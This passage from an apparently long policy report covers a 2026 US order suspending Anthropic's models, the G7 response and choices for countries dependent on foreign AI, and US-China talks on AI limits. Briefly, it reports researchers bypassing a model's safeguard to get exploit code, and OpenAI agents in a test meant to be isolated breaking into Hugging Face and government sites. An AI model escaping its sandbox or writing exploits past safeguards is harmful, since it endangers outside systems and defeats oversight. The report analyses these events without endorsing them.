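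| Afternoon | Amodei defends the safeguards and asks for more time and information; Bessent tells him he is making a "bad decision" | Unnamed officials |
| 5.21 pm | An export-control letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrives | Anthropic's public statement; an official confirmed that the department sent a letter |
| By 10 pm | Both models are offline worldwide | Anthropic and press reports |

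Trump's own part is unclear. PBS reported only that he "agreed" with the concern before his team acted.

The two sides describe the afternoon differently. A senior White House official said the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. A person close to the company said there was no begging or asking, just a deadline. More than four hours passed between the 1 pm call and the letter, and by the officials' account Amodei took part in three calls, so there was time for both persuasion and threats. Reports disagree about when the 90 minutes began. The Decoder counts them from the letter, which would mean Anthropic overran by about three hours. Axios's source counts them from the 1 pm call, which fits the other times better.

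The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. American export law counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the order covered foreigners in the country, including Anthropic's own staff, as well as customers abroad. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the only safe way to obey was to block everyone, including Americans, from both models. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

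### Judging a technical claim in an afternoon

Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers bypassed a safeguard. They prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. A White House official said that the NSA had looked at the findings and that the administration felt it had "proof".

It was less clear how much this would help an attacker. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. After more thorough testing, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found them too, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed Amazon's report at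 Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending a system ask every day.

Anthropic was judging its own product, but other laboratories can repeat a test like this. Its result is also more informative than the fact that a bypass existed. Officials were right not to take the company's word on the Friday, but they could have asked the NSA or the Commerce Department's testing centre to try the same prompts on a few rival models. Neither side's account mentions such a check before the letter went out.

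The officials still had some reason to hurry. A small bypass might be the first sign of a larger one, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, is better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. Officials had also heard Amodei compare the dangers of his technology to those of a nuclear bomb. One official said they were baffled that he then wouldn't take a model down to fix a known flaw.

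The longer the model stays offline, the stronger the evidence needs to be. Suppose each day of suspension does one unit of harm, and a serious bypass left in place would do 100. A three-day pause is then worthwhile if the chance of a serious bypass exceeds 3 per cent, while an 18-day suspension needs a chance above 18 per cent. Weak evidence can therefore justify a weekend offline, and by this standard Friday's decision is easier to defend than the continued suspension. Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday to go through the evidence, but the talks ended on Tuesday with the controls still in force. According to press reports, officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists say no developer can provide.

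Some observers suspected the order was punishment for the Pentagon dispute. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said the two were unrelated. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Lin's later finding of retaliation in the first dispute makes the suspicion reasonable, but a warning from Amazon triggered the June order. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from harming it.

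The decision to name only Anthropic's models in the order is more puzzling, because Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about every leading developer's models. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That would be a good reason if the bypass had released abilities that only Mythos had, but according to Anthropic's evidence, it released abilities that many models shared.

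### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, which he called "certain trusted partners". He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. DW reported that Anthropic agreed, in exchange for the withdrawal, to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. The company said it would give official testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

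### What it cost and what the government gained

Anthropic says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. They lost access for more than two weeks, although most could use an older model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised business customers to trace every internal tool that might call on the two models and to find out which foreign employees could reach them. For two weeks, the order also kept organisations from using Mythos 5 to find security holes in their own systems, and foreign partners waited longer to regain access. Allied governments learned that Washington could cut off their citizens, along with those of its adversaries, without notice.

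The lasting commercial damage to Anthropic seems small. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut in November and that its shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day, although commentators had expected the order to frighten investors. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, but no court has confirmed that figure.

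The government got one fairly minor weakness fixed and fuller promises about testing. The promises are useful, but some extended nearly two years of existing cooperation, and an executive order of 2 June had already asked developers to submit advanced models voluntarily before release. Officials might have obtained much the same without the shutdown. They probably gained more from showing other developers what the government could do. One person told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer risk defying the White House. If so, the president gained a say over new models without asking Congress.

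### Whether a president should have such powers

The best argument for an emergency power is that a dangerous model can harm people who never dealt with its developer, while the developer earns money for as long as the model stays on sale. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that sets out a fair process based on technical facts, but objects that the June order met none of those conditions. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, was less sympathetic, saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually.

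Critics doubted that the order was legal. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems. Courts have also treated published computer code as constitutionally protected speech. Others thought the order would defeat its own purpose. Ball mocked an administration that would sell advanced chips to China but keep the best American models from Britain (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that Chinese-born researchers at American companies would go home.

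People may also stop reporting flaws. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. If a report about a minor weakness can lead to every customer losing a product overnight, a company that finds one in a partner's model may keep quiet or play it down, and the government would then know less about real dangers.

The two disputes also show that the government had little leverage over Anthropic as a customer and much more as a regulator. The Pentagon's $200 million contract was worth less than a third of one per cent of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in its spring funding round, so the company could afford to lose it. But the government could take Anthropic's best product off the world market within hours. A president might be tempted to use that regulatory power to win contract disputes. Michael was still complaining about Anthropic's restrictions on military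 use in November, so the June order evidently didn't get them removed.

Courts have restrained the government unevenly. They had months to examine the Pentagon's designation, and one struck part of it down, but the litigation continues nine months after Hegseth's decision. The June order lasted 18 days, and a company preparing to sell shares has strong reasons to settle in that time instead of suing, so the legal doubts Bullock raised may go untested until another order lasts longer. Congress could partly address this by allowing an emergency suspension of a few days and requiring the government to present an independent technical finding before extending it.

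## Choices of countries that depend on foreign AI

Most countries will have no AGI developer subject to their own laws. Their citizens and armies will use systems from the United States or China, on terms that officials there can change. A US government order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide, showed how quickly those terms could change. Three days later, the G7 leaders met at Evian, France.

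### What leaders asked for at Evian

The foreign governments mainly wanted an exemption from the ban on foreigners using American frontier models. On the sidelines of the opening dinner, delegates discussed one with Howard Lutnick, who had sent Anthropic the order. The exemption would give access to a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026).

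Leaders gave Washington different reasons to agree. Emmanuel Macron, France's president and the summit's host, appealed to American commercial interests, saying that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, pointed out that European and American financial systems are connected. No European bank yet had access to Mythos, so attackers with similar tools might find a bank's weaknesses before its own staff did. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted close coordination with Washington but also said Europe had to catch up. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, put more weight on independence. On his way to the summit, he said the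 order showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

The heads of the three leading American AI companies joined the leaders for lunch on the last day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI might be better than people at everything within one or two years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of three to five. All three company heads wanted international rules. Hassabis suggested a standards body led by the United States. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an international forum that would set testing standards and analyse risks impartially. Amodei wanted an American-led coalition of democracies to control access to the technology, and urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter".

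Altman told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to companies like his. He also said that OpenAI was an American company and would be governed by American law, though it respected the sovereignty of the other democracies in the room (Ya Libnan's *New global order* (2026)). The remark about American law was probably the most useful of the lunch for a leader worried about another cut-off, because it meant that no company's promise could override an order from Washington.

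People familiar with the lunch say that nobody there mentioned the June order directly. In their written statement, the G7 leaders didn't promise anyone access. They asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the effects of frontier AI, and cybersecurity experts to share more information. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, announced a more ambitious plan, which ministers were to finalise in September, for democracies to set common standards. The G7 Research Group (2026), which tracks the group's promises, judged that the summit's digital commitments were few but substantial. They still fell well short of what the foreign leaders had requested.

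### What changed after the summit

The US government lifted the controls on 30 June. Macron and the others may have helped, but Anthropic's new safeguards and its promises to American officials are enough to explain the decision. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Foreign governments then got access slowly and incompletely. Anthropic offered Mythos to the European Union's cybersecurity agency in late May, but the agency was still testing it on 10 September. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) says the agency received Mythos 5, not the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute, which was among the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, didn't get the new version either. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their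 newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them and secured American systems (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). Washington dropped that request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

Macron's plan did worse. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held meetings in September and October to set up a high-level G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. She told the French Senate that the United States wouldn't join a statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for its own assessment. A White House official called the proposal vague and worried about bureaucracy (UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026)). Jiji Press' *G7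 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* presented the October meeting as an agreement to strengthen cooperation. Both accounts can be true, since ministers can endorse cooperation without setting up a body to carry it out.

### Five options

Governments without a leading developer have five main options, and most combine several of them.

| Option | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
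| Align with a leading power | Some freedom to regulate AI and to trade with that power's rivals | The leading power can still change the terms |
| Build national models | Money, chips, electricity and scarce researchers | The models usually trail the best foreign ones and still need foreign chips |
| Pool resources with other countries | Long negotiations over who pays, hosts and decides | A partner may leave for a better deal of its own |
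| Hedge between suppliers | Duplicate systems, and suspicion from each supplier's government | Suppliers under the same government can all stop at once |
| Press for international limits | Diplomatic effort, and perhaps worse access if it annoys the leading powers | The leading powers can refuse |

Hedging by using a second American supplier protects a country less than it appears to. While the European Commission waited for Mythos, it could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a similar product from OpenAI. A second supplier helps if one company refuses to supply Europe, but not if the US government orders both to stop. Suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of cutting off a customer in a given year. The customer's chance of losing both is 1 per cent if the two risks are independent, but still 10 per cent if the only risk is a single government order that covers both companies.

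To hedge effectively, a country therefore needs suppliers under different governments, or models that nobody can withdraw. Chinese developers offer several models that anyone can download and run. The Chinese government can't switch off a copy already on a Dutch or Brazilian computer, but the user still needs chips to run it and depends on the developer for improvements. The model may also have been trained to avoid subjects that the Communist Party dislikes.

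### Europe

Negele and colleagues found that Europe hosted only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure in 2025, although the European Union produces about a sixth of the world's economic output. European models were 6 to 12 months behind the best ones. Few leading researchers worked in Europe, its start-ups received a small share of global AI funding, and electricity cost considerably more than in the United States. Europe's record on adoption was mixed, but it was probably somewhat behind there too.

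These gaps are hard to close because the rest of the world is also adding capacity. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year, Europe would have to multiply its own by 12 to raise its share from 5 to 15 per cent in two years. It would need to find sites and electricity for the new capacity while paying more for power than its competitors.

Having older models matters more for some uses than others. A year-old model may be good enough for translating documents or helping a factory plan its maintenance. But a bank defending itself against cyberattacks could be in serious trouble if its model is a year behind the attacker's. So Europe can reasonably accept older models in much of its economy while pushing hard for access to new ones for security.

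The Commission has largely followed that combination. In June it proposed a package to expand European AI, cloud computing and chipmaking, and it plans "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. Later that month, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. A Commission spokesman said the EU's laws were "not up for negotiation" in its talks with Washington. This position protects Europe's right to regulate, but companies may respond by launching products there later, as Apple and Meta did with some AI features in 2024.

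Companies have also begun to pool resources. Cohere, a Canadian developer, bought Germany's Aleph Alpha and, at the Evian summit, offered other G7 countries a partnership in which customers would own their models, data and computing power. In June, Canada's government announced its own plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. Governments could share the cost of a large model through a joint project of this kind, but each will want to host the data centres, gain the jobs and hold a veto.

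Negele and colleagues recommend that the European Commission's president first order a report on preparing for AGI, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. They worry that Europe will otherwise have to choose between deep dependence on foreign systems and economic marginalisation. A report would help the EU's 27 governments agree on what they face, but it would take time, and if Amodei's forecast is right, AGI could arrive before the EU has acted on the recommendations.

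### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the money, land and cheap energy that American AI companies need for new data centres. Their rulers can commit all three quickly because they don't need the consent of an elected legislature. They want advanced chips in return, partly to build an industry that will last after oil.

The largest deal followed President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The two governments announced that the Emirati company G42 would build an AI campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The UAE agreed to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to stop chips from being diverted. It also promised to finance data centres in the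 United States at least as large as those at home, on top of an earlier pledge to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years.

American officials had worried for years that G42's ties to China would give Chinese organisations access to American chips. G42 promised to cut those ties before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The Gulf states therefore got chips partly by giving up some freedom to hedge between Washington and Beijing.

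The United States has approved chip exports in instalments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, each to import the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. A GB300 needs roughly two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so G42's allocation would use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4 per cent of the planned campus's power capacity. Washington can therefore check how G42 behaves before approving chips for the rest of the campus.

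This arrangement favours the United States more as time passes. The Gulf states can use their money as leverage until they have spent it, but they will need new chips every few years. Having the chips also doesn't guarantee them access to the best models. Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, said after the June order that trusted partners should help design controls on AI, so that they could apply similar standards instead of having rules imposed on them. Computing in the Gulf is also physically at risk. The war with Iran disrupted the region's trade in 2026, and a foreign company that puts a large share of its computing there has to consider how it would cope with another war.

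### India and Pax Silica

India can offer AI companies a market of more than 1.4 billion people, which the Gulf can't. That market is worth more for its future growth than its current revenue, since most Indians can't afford a subscription priced for Americans. In November 2025, OpenAI began offering Indian users a free year of one of its paid plans. Such offers benefit Indian users, but local developers then have to compete with a free product from a better-funded company.

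India's government has tried to build its own AI while also aligning with other countries. In March 2024 it approved 103.7 billion rupees, then about $1.25 billion, for a five-year programme of subsidised computing, models, training and help for start-ups. That is less than 2 per cent of what Anthropic raised in its spring funding round, so the programme can't aim to win a general AI race. In 2025 the government gave the start-up Sarvam AI access to 4,096 Nvidia chips to build a national model. Sarvam's founder Vivek Raghavan represented India among the company heads at Evian.

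India became the tenth signatory of Pax Silica on 20 February 2026. The United States had launched the group two months earlier to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could exploit that reliance to apply pressure. India brings skilled workers and the ability to process critical minerals. It also committed to regulation that favours innovation, which the announcement contrasted with "fear-based" rules elsewhere (News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026)). If Indian voters later demand stricter rules on AI, the United States will be able to cite that commitment when objecting to them.

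On 15 November, India, the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration. No EU country signed, and neither did Saudi Arabia. The signatories agreed to work together to protect sensitive technology, including the software, materials and knowledge behind AI, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power systems and communications. Tseng (2026) notes in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that the text refers to "hostile actors" without naming China. A Chinese spokeswoman nevertheless criticised "exclusive groupings".

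The declaration's preamble, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". The five proposed working groups cover regulation, adoption, supply chains, secure trade hubs and the security of AI itself, but none is specifically about guaranteeing members access to frontier models. The UAE's account, WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), says members discussed what these groups could deliver within six months.

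Supporters see such alliances as a source of independence. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's national AI directorate, argues that countries build real technological sovereignty through "deep alliances" and not in isolation (Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*). His argument makes sense for supply chains, since no country can make everything. It is less convincing for frontier models, because the order still cut off citizens of Britain, Japan and South Korea, which had joined Pax Silica before June.

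### Why governments pay for models in their own languages

India's census counts 121 languages with at least 10,000 speakers, and foreign models have long worked much worse in some of them than in English. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a large multiple-choice exam in 2023, the model scored 85.5 per cent in English and 62 per cent in Telugu, the first language of about 80 million people. The gap has since narrowed for widely spoken languages. On a professionally translated version of the same exam, GPT-5 scored about 90 per cent in Hindi in 2025, but only about 81 per cent in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language.

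AI models can also cost more to use in smaller languages. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in "Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages" (2023) that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Speakers of a language that needs more tokens pay more for the same answer and can fit less text into a conversation.

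A model can also be fluent without sharing its users' values. "Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models" (2024), by Yan Tao and colleagues, compared five OpenAI models' answers to questions from international values surveys with those of people in more than 100 countries. The models' answers most resembled those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. For a government that worries about children asking a foreign assistant about marriage or religion, this is a stronger reason to act than exam scores. But when the researchers told the newer models to answer as a person from a given country, the answers moved closer to local values for more than 70 per cent of countries. Such instructions may therefore solve much of the problem at a lower cost than building a new model.

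Most governments have spent modestly on models of their own. The Netherlands put €13.5 million into GPT-NL, and Singapore committed 70 million Singapore dollars to a programme for South-East Asian languages. These sums can pay for good data and for adapting an existing model, but not for training a frontier model. Several versions of Singapore's SEA-LION started from models by Google and Meta, and a version released in November 2025 started from Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore improved the models' handling of languages such as Burmese and Tamil, but it inherited many of the foreign developers' earlier choices.

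India has gone further. In February 2026 Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which it said it had trained from scratch. It still used American chips for the training. The company reported strong results in Indian languages, though buyers have good reason to want independent tests before relying on them.

Iceland worked with OpenAI on GPT-4, and volunteers corrected the model's Icelandic. This cost little and reached Icelanders through a product they already used, but OpenAI kept control of the model. That is probably a good choice for a small country whose main concern is that its language might disappear from digital life. A country that fears a foreign government's influence over its schools or courts needs a model it can run itself, even if that model is worse. Its citizens have reason to be wary of a government-run model too, because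 a government that controls the national assistant can also steer its answers.

### A Canadian rehearsal

More than a year before Evian, Canada had considered much worse situations than a cut-off. On 26 March 2025 its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a one-day exercise in Ottawa with the think tank CIGI. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed five scenarios for 2030, which differed in how capable AI became, whether people could control it, and how many developers were at the frontier.

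| Scenario for 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | Criminals and terrorists misuse existing AI | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced AI short of AGI | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast war between their owners | Cooperate internationally to prevent conflict |
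| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves everyone |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | Human extinction | Cooperate internationally to stop anyone from building it |

Canada could carry out much of the advice in the first two rows by itself. In the other three, its safety depends on agreements with countries that may not want them. The organisers chose the scenarios to bring out neglected risks, so having three such scenarios out of five isn't an estimate of how likely these worlds are. But the exercise suggests that a dependent country's domestic choices matter less as AI becomes more powerful, which is a reason to start negotiating early.

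The resulting report recommends that if the AI powers won't cooperate, other governments should prepare agreements that those powers could join later. Carney's government later tried something similar when it proposed a "technology stability board" in September 2026 to evaluate models before release (Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The proposal is based on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations but can't force countries to follow them.

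### Whether dependent countries could constrain the leaders together

Together, these countries have considerable leverage in theory. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory that AI processors need, and the Gulf states have capital. The citizens and companies of these countries also make up a large part of the AI market. If they all refused to supply or buy from a country that developed AGI recklessly, that country would lose valuable suppliers and customers.

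The race model of Abraham and colleagues can show how much business countries that depend on foreign AI would have to withhold. In the earlier example, coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and the harm from haste is 5, so both countries race. Suppose that foreign customers would buy AGI only from a country that had not rushed, and that their business makes up part of the 100. If that business is worth more than 10, racing alone earns less than mutual restraint, so mutual restraint becomes stable. If it is worth more than 24, holding back is the better choice even against a rival that races.

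Those figures are possible if AGI is mainly a commercial product. If it would also bring a decisive military advantage, foreign sales may be a tiny part of its value, and the threat of a boycott would hardly matter. The customers would also have to carry out the boycott. A government that refused to buy AGI would give up growth, medical research and perhaps its own defence, while any neighbour that broke the boycott would enjoy all of them.

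A leading power can break up a coalition of dependent countries by offering one member a private deal. Suppose ten countries want a promise that Washington won't cut them off without notice, and at least eight must withhold supplies to get it. The promise is worth 10 to each country, and each country that withholds supplies loses 4. If exactly eight take part, each gains 6 and none wants to leave, because the promise would disappear. But if Washington offers one of them private access worth 7, that country gains more by accepting than by staying, and the other seven withhold supplies without getting the promise. The "trusted partners" scheme that leaders requested at Evian could have this effect, since every government would want to be on the list.

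There has been little evidence since June that dependent countries can impose limits on Washington. The other six G7 members couldn't persuade it to join a group for testing models and sharing information. On 19 November President Trump told leaders of Pacific economies that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and wouldn't allow it (ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). Pax Silica may weaken dependent countries' position further, because it commits several of the countries with the most useful supplies to protecting those supplies under American leadership.

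Countries that depend on foreign AI have done better when they asked for less. At a remote meeting that Macron organised on 9 November, seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, agreed to disclose known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain regained early access to models in October, if the Telegraph's report is right. Nobody has publicly explained that reversal, but American developers use the testing skills of Britain's institute, so Washington had something to lose by excluding Britain. Other dependent countries could gain similar influence by becoming good at work the leading powers need, such as evaluating models, making components or investigating incidents.

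## The American and Chinese presidents' answer to calls for a slowdown in 2026

Foreign governments had little success in limiting what Washington did with AI. In 2026 some of the people who build frontier models also asked for limits, and they wanted political leaders to make rivals slow down together. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. By the end of the third meeting they had not agreed to slow any AI development, but they had agreed to warn each other about AI accidents and, according to American officials, to keep people involved in major military decisions.

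### What the industry asked for

The summer's incidents made the requests urgent. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, in a hacking test that was supposed to be isolated, broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government portal and several US government sites, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed. Such break-ins concern heads of government as well as companies, because a foreign state could mistake one for a deliberate attack.

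Employees of AI companies called for a slowdown in an open letter in July 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, posted "Dario is right".

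The companies could not do the rest without government help. A company that slows down by itself loses customers to those that don't. Competitors that agree to delay their products may break competition law, and no American company can make a Chinese one join. The American president could impose the same limits on every American developer, legally protect an agreement among them, or negotiate with Beijing. He could also decide that the companies were exaggerating the danger.

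### The Washington summit and the accord with companies

Trump had called warnings of catastrophe a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice. Prosecutors usually act after somebody has done harm, so he was choosing to punish misuse instead of restricting development beforehand.

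Xi told Trump that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development under human control’*. He also said that competition should be "a race of catching up with one another". His reported remarks proposed neither a pause nor a limit on training. The two men were closer than they sounded, because Xi was asking for a principle rather than the regulation Trump was refusing.

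The two governments agreed to two modest steps, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Officials would exchange views on risks and benefits in a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and would use a communication channel to handle AI incidents. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump then said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of at least a year over China.

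Campbell (2026) had expected roughly this outcome two days before the summit. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, he thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely but narrower cooperation possible. The outcome went slightly further than the previous attempt in May 2024, when about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in Geneva. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about export controls. They reached no concrete agreement and scheduled no second meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024).

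On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force. It partly meets Amodei's request for outside scrutiny but does not address his request to coordinate the pace of development. An auditor may still find things that alarm investors or Congress, if the company gives the auditor enough access and allows it to publish the results.

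### Shenzhen, and what has followed

By mid-November the incident channel was not yet working. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that officials who needed to discuss an incident mostly contacted one another directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The governments also had not explained which incidents would qualify or what each would have to tell the other, a gap Berkowitz (2026) had pointed out in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

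Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had discussed the channel with China's vice-premier He Lifeng. In a speech on 10 November, he said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met nine days later.

Trump's statements around the meeting seem to conflict. He told the Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow "globalist regulation" of AI. He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but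 offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them.

The statements fit together if Trump objects to international bodies more than to safety rules. He would be free to interpret or drop a private understanding with Xi. His government has taken the same position with the G20, the group of large economies whose leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In September a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Sources told Patrick (2026) that the Americans had cut the summit's agenda so far that it would mainly serve as a setting for the two presidents to meet (*G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*).

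Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Tariffs will take up some of the time they could spend on AI, because their trade truce expires on 10 January. As of early December, neither government appears to have published a text of the guardrails.

### Two accounts of a military pledge

The evidence for the most striking result of Shenzhen is a television interview Bessent gave to CNBC on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)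 reports the remarks.

The first promise covers every military decision involving AI, down to a drone choosing between two trucks. The last covers only the launch of a major operation, so an army could keep that promise while machines chose all the targets afterward.

The Chinese account is even vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account also mentions no limits on military systems. Neither government put the pledge in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

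Compared with the promise that Joe Biden and Xi made two years earlier, this one is broader but much less solid.

| | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Trump and Xi, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions, or only major operations, depending on Bessent's wording |
| American account | Written White House statement | Television interview the next day |
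| Chinese account | Official summary makes the same point | General call for human control of AI |
| Means of checking | None announced | None announced |

Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* noted at the time that nobody knew whether the 2024 statement would lead to further talks or action.

A commitment that only Washington reports calls for caution. After the Beijing summit in May, the White House said Xi had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearizing North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither claim, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Beijing's silence isn't a denial, and since Xi accepted the nuclear version in 2024, he may well have accepted a broader one in conversation. But the evidence for a shared sentiment is stronger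 than the evidence for a rule that Chinese officers must now follow.

### What human control could mean

A person can be involved in a machine's decision to use force in several ways.

| Human role | What the person does | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | Examines a target and says yes or no | Finds and proposes targets |
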